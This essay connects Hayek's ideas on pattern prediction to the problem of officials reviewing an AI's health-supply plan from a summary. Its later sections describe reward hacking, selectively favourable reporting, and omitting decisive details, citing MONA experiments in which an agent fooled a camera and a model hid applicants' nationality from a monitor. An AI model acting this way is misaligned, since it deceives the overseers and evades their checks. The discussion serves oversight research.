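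The same prediction is not enough for a minister who mainly wants the poorest families to eat. If she also rations the 60 loaves, some may reach families who could not pay 20 pence. To decide whether that is worth 20 fewer loaves a day, she would want to know who goes without.

Hayek's more general reason for caution was that people who wrongly believe they can produce a particular result in society tend to give some authority new power over others. Even if that power is not bad in itself, he expected its use to disrupt the market. He thought overconfidence does little harm in physics, where an experiment that attempts the impossible may still teach scientists something.

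### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Hayek imagined several mothers whose children are desperately ill. They could never agree on whose child the doctor should see first, but they would readily agree beforehand that he should visit them in a regular order that saves him time. Each mother accepts the rule because it improves her own child's chances, although some children will fare worse than they would have under another rule.

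This agreement depends on the mothers not knowing whose child will come last. If the doctor always starts at the north end of the village, a mother at the south end can foresee that it will be hers, and she may prefer a less efficient rule. Hayek likewise wrote that we can assume a rule improves everyone's chances equally only because we cannot predict its actual results.

Hayek also assumes that a rule is good if it improves people's chances on the whole, and that nobody has a right to a particular result. These are value judgements, and neither follows from the theory of complex phenomena, so someone could accept everything he wrote about prediction and still believe that society owes every sick child a doctor.

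### Can an outcome be unjust if nobody chose it?

Hayek denied that people have a right to particular results partly because he thought only conduct can be just or unjust. He considered it a mistake to apply these words to a situation that nobody brought about. He compared the market to a game of skill and luck, in which players can cheat, but if nobody does, it makes no sense to call the score unjust.

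Hayek thought people had to learn from their pay where others need their work. If builders switch from slate to tiles, slate cutters who have done nothing wrong will earn less, and the loss gives them a reason to change trades. Hayek did not claim that markets reward the deserving. He conceded that people's shares would often seem "very unjust" if someone had handed them out deliberately, and he regretted that popular writers such as Samuel Smiles and Horatio Alger had defended free enterprise by arguing that merit succeeds.

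Egalitarians such as the British political philosopher Raymond Plant have argued against Hayek that people can be responsible for results they foresee as well as for results they intend. Nobody decides that a particular family will be poor, but anyone can predict that people who start with little property and few skills will usually do worse in a market. This is the kind of pattern prediction Hayek thought we could make. If voters can foresee the pattern and could change it through taxes or better schools, they bear some responsibility for it. Hayek's wording leaves room for this objection, because he allowed that a situation can be unjust if someone is "responsible for bringing it about or allowing it to come about."

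Hayek replied that a government could not correct the pattern without destroying what makes the market useful. He admitted that children have unequal opportunities because of choices their parents made. But to make opportunities equal, a government would have to control everything that affects a person's success, and people would then gain nothing by acting on an opportunity that only they had noticed. He also doubted that anyone could say which incomes would be just. He asked how much a nurse should earn compared with a butcher, and pointed out that nearly a century of attempts to settle wage disputes fairly had produced no rule for deciding.

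This is a good argument against letting a government set everyone's pay, but a weaker one against more limited measures. A government can tax high incomes and guarantee a minimum without working out what a nurse deserves. Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum income for people who could not earn enough in the market, though he did not think social justice required it. He and the egalitarians therefore disagree mainly about how high the minimum should be, whether people have a right to it, and whether a government should reduce inequality above it.

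### Sufficient summaries

A reviewer who has to approve a plan without knowing its detailed results needs to know that none of the possible results would change her decision. A description of the plan's effects is a sufficient summary if her decision would be the same for every outcome the description leaves open.

Suppose three regions with equal populations each wait 10 days for a medicine. A planner, who might be an official or an AI system, proposes a delivery scheme that would cut the average wait to 8 days. The waits could then be 8, 8 and 8 days, or 2, 2 and 20. A reviewer who accepts any wait up to 12 days would approve the first outcome and reject the second, so she can't decide from the average alone. If the planner adds that no region will wait more than 12 days, that rules out 2, 2 and 20. The waits could still be 6, 6 and 12, or 4, 8 and 12, but she would accept any combination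 within the limit, so she can approve the scheme without knowing the exact waits.

Another reviewer might insist that no region should wait longer than it does now. He would accept waits of 8, 8 and 8 days but reject 6, 6 and 12, so he needs a limit of 10 days instead of 12. Whether a summary is enough therefore depends on the reviewer's standards, and a planner who doesn't know them may leave out information the reviewer needs.

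Sometimes the average alone is enough. If the average wait is 13 days, at least one region waits 13 days or more, so a reviewer who allows no region to wait more than 12 days can reject the scheme. If the average is 4 days, the three regions' waits add up to 12 days, so none can exceed her limit and she can approve it. With 100 regions, the average would have to be no more than about three hours to guarantee this.

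The figure for each region may also be an average. If half a region's patients wait 2 days and the other half 22, the region's average is 12 days and the planner has kept his promise. A reviewer who cares about patients should therefore ask for a limit on how long any patient waits.

Such limits are harder to predict than averages. One flooded road could push a wait past the limit while hardly changing the average across 100 regions. If the planner says only that the limit will probably hold, the reviewer has to decide how much risk of a longer wait she will accept.

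Hayek's test for a good society was how good the chances would be for a person picked at random. Gray notes in Econlib that this resembles the approach of the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Hayek thought his differences with Rawls were "more verbal than substantial," but the medicine example suggests they are substantial. Someone who does not know which region she will live in can expect to wait 10 days now, and 8 days on average if the regional waits become 2, 2 and 20 days. If she only wants a shorter average wait, the change passes Hayek's test. Rawls wanted society's basic institutions to make the worst-off as well off as possible, and the same reasoning here would favour keeping everyone's wait at 10 days. But if no patient can survive more than 12 days without the medicine, the change would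 lower a random patient's chance of survival from certainty to two in three, so it would fail Hayek's test too.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

The 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, probably killed two to three million people through hunger and disease. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that one could not tell from the total food supply who would starve. He estimated that Bengal had about 5% less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, but 13% more than in 1941, when there was no famine.

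Sen looked instead at how much food people in each occupation could get with what they owned or earned. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of rice rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to more than 30 the following May. At those prices, a farm labourer whose wages had not changed could buy less than half as much rice as before. Farm labourers, fishermen and transport workers were among those who suffered most. Peasants who grew their own rice did much better, as did sharecroppers, who kept part of the crop. Many people in Calcutta also suffered less, because the government and large employers supplied them with cheap rice.

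As in Hayek's tin example, the higher price of rice made people use less of a scarce good. But the people who cut back most were often the poorest, not those who needed rice least. A starving person without money has no effect on the price. Bengal was not a free market, however, because other provinces restricted rice exports, which kept out supplies the high price might have attracted.

Several scholars dispute Sen's figures. The economist Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had badly underestimated the shortage. In 2003 the historian Mark Tauger pointed out that the official harvest figures were unreliable, and that records from two rice research stations suggest a plant disease had ruined much of the crop at the end of 1942. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda also thinks food was seriously short, and blames the wartime authorities for failing to bring in enough. Sen replied to Bowbrick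 that his argument did not depend on a normal food supply, since a bad harvest can itself leave people unable to get food.

The size of the shortage affects what officials could have decided from an accurate total. If a province has less food than its people need to stay alive, some will starve however officials share it out, just as an average wait of 13 days means that some region waits at least that long. The total would then be enough to show that Bengal needed emergency imports. With more food than that, everyone might survive or millions might die, depending on who could get it. The official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated in 1945 that Bengal's supplies for 1943 were enough for about 49 weeks, which would have given everyone about 6% less than a normal year's food if shared equally. Even if the harvest was as bad as Tauger thinks, the total could not have shown officials that fishermen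 needed help more urgently than sharecroppers.

By comparing wages with the price of rice for each occupation and district, officials could have seen which groups were losing the ability to feed themselves. They did not need a forecast for every household either. The comparison would have given them knowledge of a pattern, because it relates kinds of worker to the price of food without predicting what will happen to each person. It would still have missed people who had lost their work, so officials would also have had to count the unemployed.

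### Does Hayek's advice need knowledge he denies us?

Hayek's advice to set general rules and accept the results is itself a policy, and anyone who recommends it must expect it to work better than the alternatives. In *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (1982), the political theorist Norman Barry thought this was a serious difficulty for Hayek's later work, where Hayek argued that we cannot predict the effects of changing our inherited rules, apart from minor adjustments. Barry asked how anyone could then criticize an evolved order that restricts freedom.

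Hayek sometimes treated the survival of rules as evidence in their favor, arguing that groups with better rules had been more successful. Barry replied that many illiberal institutions have survived too. One of his examples was the sovereignty of the British Parliament, which developed without a plan and, in his view, weakened both the rule of law and the market economy. A company that makes things nobody wants loses money, but Barry saw no similar mechanism for getting rid of bad laws. The economist James Buchanan, whose criticism Gray discusses in Econlib, argued that if whatever evolves counts as efficient, reformers have no independent standard for judging it. Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school, had avoided this problem by judging laws on their usefulness, whatever their origin.

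Pattern prediction gives Hayek a better answer. To prefer market rules, he doesn't have to predict who will get rich, but he does have to predict what kind of order the rules will produce and how it compares with the kind planning produces. Gray interprets him in much this way, as an indirect utilitarian who judges whole systems of rules, rather than individual actions, by their effects on human welfare. This is consistent with Hayek's account of what we can know, but he still needs evidence that market rules produce a better kind of order. His opponents can make pattern predictions too. Someone who predicts that a higher minimum income will reduce destitution, without saying which families it will help, claims no more foresight than Hayek does.

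Hayek's position is more vulnerable to the theory problem from *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*. A government may overlook a condition that a good market order needs, just as a gardener may not know that blueberries need acid soil. Hayek's own proposals carried this risk. In the 1970s he recommended that governments give up their monopoly of money and let banks issue rival currencies, which he expected to keep money stable. Barry notes that earlier advocates of ending government control of money had expected a currency based on a commodity such as gold, whereas Hayek thought competing paper currencies would work. He had very little experience of such a system to draw on, so he was recommending a major change in the rules largely because of the pattern his theory predicted.

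## Reviewing an AI's plan from a pattern-level summary

Economists could follow Hayek's reasoning about private currencies before deciding whether to trust his prediction. An AI system may one day propose a superhuman plan, one whose reasoning or consequences human experts cannot work through. People might then have to judge the plan from a pattern-level summary, which describes the kind of outcome to expect but not the particulars. Any lesson drawn from Hayek's theory for this case is an inference. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people judging an AI's answers, arguments or code.

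Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system to redesign the network that supplies medicines to a country's 3,000 clinics. The plan sets out which of 200 suppliers will fill each of 60 warehouses, how much stock each warehouse will hold and where every lorry will go. It contains two million instructions, and five officials have two weeks to approve or reject it. An official who read one instruction a second for eight hours a day would need 69 days to finish, and would still not know how the instructions work together.

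The AI therefore gives the officials a short summary. If the main port stays open, the average wait for a delivery will fall from 9 days to 7, no clinic will wait more than 12 days for an essential medicine, and costs will fall by a tenth.

### Who lacks the knowledge?

Hayek's central planner lacked the dispersed knowledge that a good plan requires. Here the AI may have much of that knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect future headquarters to, but the officials reviewing its plan lack it.

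An economist who predicts that a tax will raise the price of soap by 1.5 to 4 pence may be telling the minister everything she knows, whereas the AI may have far more information than it includes in its summary. The officials can therefore ask it for details that Hayek's economist could not have supplied, but they also depend on what it selects to tell them.

The summary still has some gaps of the kind Hayek described. The AI may know that a clinic will receive its deliveries on Tuesdays, but not whether a supplier will respond to lower prices by giving up a cheap antibiotic. Marking which details the AI left out to save space and which it could not predict would help the officials. They could then ask to see the omitted details, and decide how much risk to accept where nobody knows the answer.

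### What a summary can settle

A pattern-level summary can rule out some outcomes, and Hayek thought predictions of what will not happen could matter more than most other forecasts. The 12-day limit takes one sentence to state and covers 3,000 clinics and every essential medicine. That is enough for an official whose only demand is that nobody waits longer than 12 days.

The officials can also check such a limit while the plan is under way. Suppose they try the plan in 60 clinics first. If the plan would break the limit in one clinic in 20, and the failures are independent, there is a 95% chance that the trial will reveal at least one failure. If it would break the limit in one clinic in 1,000, the chance is about 6%. A trial therefore tends to reveal common failures but miss rare ones. It also comes too late for steps that nobody can undo, such as closing a factory.

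There is some evidence that people like to check an AI's work along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people supervised AI agents on multi-step tasks. Confirming the agent's actions at intermediate points cut task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. A ministry would care less about speed than about whether its checks came early enough to prevent harm to patients.

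Hayek's contrast between the gardener and the craftsman suggests that pattern-level summaries suit plans that change rules better than plans that allocate specific goods. The AI might propose only a change in the rules, such as letting every clinic order from any warehouse and making the warehouses publish their stock each evening. Nobody would know in advance which clinic will order what, so a description of the pattern would leave out little that anyone could have told the officials. But if a plan sends 400 boxes of an antibiotic to one town and none to the next, the AI has already made that choice, and officials who approve the plan from a summary are approving a decision they have not seen. Shalizi had the same worry about letting citizens vote on summaries of plans.

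Even a change of rules is harder to approve from a pattern-level summary when the AI is good at prediction. In Hayek's example, mothers could agree on a doctor's route because none of them knew whose child he would reach last. If the AI can predict that its new ordering rule will leave the northern districts short every winter, people there have good reason to ask for that prediction before they accept the rule.

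### When the missing detail would change the verdict

The AI's plan might meet the 12-day limit by closing the 40 clinics that are hardest to reach. An official who learned this might reject the plan at once, even though everything in the summary is true.

Researchers have begun to study similar problems in software. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a collection of test cases meant to help people find the decisions by AI coding agents that most need checking. One part covers omitted requirements, another covers substitutions that change what a program does, and a third uses real exchanges between users and AI agents to mark the points a user should verify. Software is easier to check than a health service because a reviewer can run a program and compare the result with the request, while few people could write down everything they expect of a clinic.

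The officials' best reply is to state their standards before they see the summary. They might require that no clinic closes, no patient travels more than an hour further and no region's waits get longer. The AI then has to search the outcomes its summary leaves open and report any that would break these standards. This would expose the 40 closures if the AI searches thoroughly and reports honestly.

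People often discover what they care about only when they see a particular case, so the officials should also look at some details that nobody asked the AI to explain. They could choose clinics at random and read everything the plan would change there. A sample of 50 clinics has about an even chance of including at least one of the 40 that would close, and a sample of 200 has about a 94% chance.

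### Conditions the officials cannot check

The forecast about waits holds only if the port stays open, and anyone can see whether it does. But it may also depend on suppliers accepting new contracts, drivers staying in their jobs and hundreds of other conditions in the AI's model. If waits reach 16 days, the AI could truthfully blame a condition that the officials had no way to check.

Officials can find out whether some conditions matter to their decision by asking what happens if they fail. Suppose the longest wait is 12 days with the port open and 19 days with it closed. An official who would accept 20 days doesn't need to know whether the port will stay open. An official who would accept only 15 days does, and she may want an independent forecast.

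Other conditions have early signs that people can observe. If the plan works only while suppliers keep enough stock, the ministry can count the stock every week and suspend the plan when the stock falls below an agreed level, which must be high enough to leave time to act. The officials then don't have to trust the AI's reasons for expecting the suppliers to cooperate.

The ministry should take these measurements with instruments that the AI doesn't control. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong in a simple simulation. An agent on a small grid with two blocks earned a point for each one it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to push one block in front of the camera and then score twice.

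### What the AI itself has overlooked

Even an honest AI can mislead the officials if its theory is incomplete. In the terms of *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, it would have a theory problem as well as a data problem. Suppose the lorries that bring medicines to the clinics also take blood samples back to the laboratories. The ministry's records cover only deliveries, so the AI has no information about the samples. It cuts each clinic's deliveries from two a week to one, and samples begin to spoil. Waits for medicines are as short as the AI predicted, but patients wait longer for a diagnosis.

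Hayek complained in his Nobel lecture that social scientists often treat whatever "happens to be accessible to measurement" as important. An AI that learns from an organization's records could easily make the same mistake. Asking it to check its work would not help much, because it would rely on the same records.

A nurse who saw the new timetable would probably notice the problem immediately. The best reply to this objection is therefore to show the plan to people who know things the AI doesn't, giving each person the part that affects her own work. The ministry could also let the clinics in a trial report any change they notice, instead of measuring only the results the AI predicted.

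It is uncertain how long people will keep this advantage. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they talked with the model for longer. Recchia and colleagues think many participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer when they did not. That strategy helps less as models answer more questions correctly on their own. The nurse's knowledge may remain an advantage for longer than exam knowledge, because it concerns one place and nobody has written it down.

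### Twenty indicators

An AI can also mislead people by choosing which true patterns to report. Suppose the ministry could measure the plan's effects with 20 indicators, of which 14 would improve and 6 would get worse. The AI reports that average waits, fuel use, storage costs, paperwork and expired stock will all fall. It does not mention that vaccine shortages will become more common, or that waits in remote villages will grow.

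All five claims are true, but together they rule out very little. An AI that chooses which indicators to report can list five improvements whenever at least five exist, so its report is compatible with a plan that makes the other 15 indicators worse. If the officials had drawn five indicators at random, they would have had about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the six that got worse.

If the AI's developers trained it on whether officials approved its plans, it could learn to report good news because good news won approval, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

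The officials can deal with this trick by fixing the list of indicators before the AI starts work and requiring a figure for each one. They would then see all six bad results and could decide whether the 14 improvements outweighed them. Comparing the counts would not be enough, since a rise in vaccine shortages may matter more than any saving in fuel and paperwork.

With a fixed list, the AI may find a plan that does well on all 20 indicators at the expense of something not on the list. A ministry could keep some indicators secret from the AI, or pay a second team to look for damage the list misses. Either precaution makes selective reporting harder, but neither guarantees that someone will think of the blood samples.

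### Letting the officials ask

Officials could also ask the AI their own questions instead of reading its summary. Hayek remarked that people can use a theory of a pattern to answer specific questions even when nobody can list every possibility. On any day, each of the 60 warehouses may be open or closed, which gives more than a billion billion combinations, too many for anyone to list what would happen in each. But an official can still ask whether any clinic would be cut off if two warehouses closed. If every clinic is within a day's drive of three warehouses that each hold enough stock for it, the answer is no, whichever two close.

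Questions let each official apply her own standards, which the AI may not know. They also make it harder for the AI to avoid a subject, because it no longer chooses what to discuss. But an official can only ask about what occurs to her, and she must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people do this in an experiment with 192 participants. Each answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first guessed, then questioned a language model as they pleased, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers without questioning it.

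Half of the participants also read arguments that the model wrote for both answers. The arguments did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but these participants were right more often when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant noticed that the model had contradicted itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The researchers warn that these methods would not work against a model that was wrong but consistent, or one that was good at lying.

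In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. All saw an answer from GPT-4, a more capable model that was also right 75% of the time on these questions. For half of the freelancers, GPT-4 also listed points to research to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

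The second result counts against letting an AI suggest which questions the officials should ask about its own plan. Both experiments used models from 2023, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes might also be harder to catch. Each question in the experiments had a correct answer that an expert already knew, whereas an official planning a health service can't find out from online research how suppliers will behave next winter.

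### A second AI that argues against the plan

The officials might do better if another AI argued against the plan. If it found the 40 closures, it could point them out without explaining all two million instructions, and the officials could check them for themselves. In this method, which researchers call debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Its supporters hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one.

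Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried the method on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream science on COVID-19. In 448 sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a claim and another argued against it. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser.

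The single adviser resembles an AI that both writes a plan and presents it to the officials. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of judges were still right at the end, even though they could question the adviser. When the judge started out wrong and the adviser argued for the right answer, the judge switched to it 74.7% of the time. The adviser was therefore more persuasive when it was right, but not by enough to make it safe to rely on.

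A larger experiment also favoured debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew much about. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, with three turns for each side and at most 100 words a turn. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while those with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started 10 points lower, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

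The results were better when Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments after a debate. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This is a reason for the five officials to record their verdicts separately before they meet, although voting on facts is simpler than voting on a plan involving competing interests.

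AI judges could read far more than officials can, but debate did not reliably help them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion when they combined different models with different instructions about whom to imitate. Panels of seven copies of one model did not improve, and their minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

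Debate may also become less reliable as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate. But in all four games, success became less likely as the supervised system grew stronger.

In both debate experiments with people, one side was right and the other wrong. In a debate about the clinics, both AI systems could tell the truth, one describing what towns will gain and the other what villages will lose. The officials would learn more about the plan but would still have to decide whose waits matter more. If both systems had learned from the ministry's records, neither would mention the blood samples.

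### Persuasion

Officials who question an AI or listen to it argue also give it a chance to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that measured how persuasive AI can be. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

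The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could supply. They wrote 294 words per message on average and replied almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human message length and speed, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them.

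These subjects involved values as well as facts, so they were closer to the merits of a health plan than Lojban grammar is. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. They mention the danger that an AI with aims its overseers don't share could persuade human auditors.

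Limiting the length and speed of the AI's answers might protect the officials somewhat, and a short summary has an advantage here over a long conversation. But the less the AI is allowed to write, the more it has to leave out, and omitting a detail can also mislead the officials.

### When there is too much to review

All these methods take time, and an AI may produce plans faster than people can examine them. This has already happened with code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. By April 2026 about 90% of these changes were labeled as AI-written.

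The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

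The obvious measures of quality did not get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and failures. The company's target was also an incomplete indicator, because a count of completed changes reflected the gain in speed but not the loss of human review.

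Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, these reviewers were doing their real jobs. Their task was still easier than the officials'. Half of the AI-written changes involved 66 lines or fewer, and a developer can test a change and reverse it if it fails. The effects of closing a clinic may take years to appear in the death rate. If an AI revised its plan for the clinics every week, the officials could easily start approving more and more revisions without comment, as the developers did.

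### Training an AI to make plans people can follow

Instead of helping people to review plans they cannot follow, developers could train AI systems to propose only steps that people can understand. The method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, called MONA, aims to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the step with the largest

reward now + expected later rewards

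It will therefore learn any sequence of steps that ends in a high score, whether or not a person can see why the sequence works. Under MONA, it learns to choose the step with the largest

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer gives her approval according to how useful she expects the step to be, before anyone sees its results.

Suppose an AI loses 1 point immediately for closing a warehouse but gains 10 later, because that warehouse was the one that recorded late deliveries. Ordinary training gives the closure a total of 9 points, which encourages it. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no good reason for the closure gives it no approval, so its total is −1 and the AI learns to avoid it.

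Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small settings. In the grid with the camera, the agent trained with MONA pushed a single block into the hole and left the camera alone. In another setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set it had not written.

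In the third setting, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A second model checked the summaries for mentions of nationality and almost never flagged them. The model trained with MONA did not learn to hide the nationality.

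The loan example shows how much a summary can convey or conceal without containing a false statement. It is also relevant to checking results as a plan proceeds. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a simulated decision turned out, instead of on whether the step looked sensible, the hidden signals came back. A ministry could safely use results to stop a bad plan, but also using them to train the AI might teach it to manipulate them.

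These settings had only a few steps or took place on a toy grid, and none involved effects on society. Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA does not prevent deception that takes a single step. An AI could still learn to write a misleading summary if that were enough to win approval.

The method also has a drawback. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The ministry might likewise never see an arrangement of warehouses that looks wasteful to every expert but would cut the longest wait to five days.
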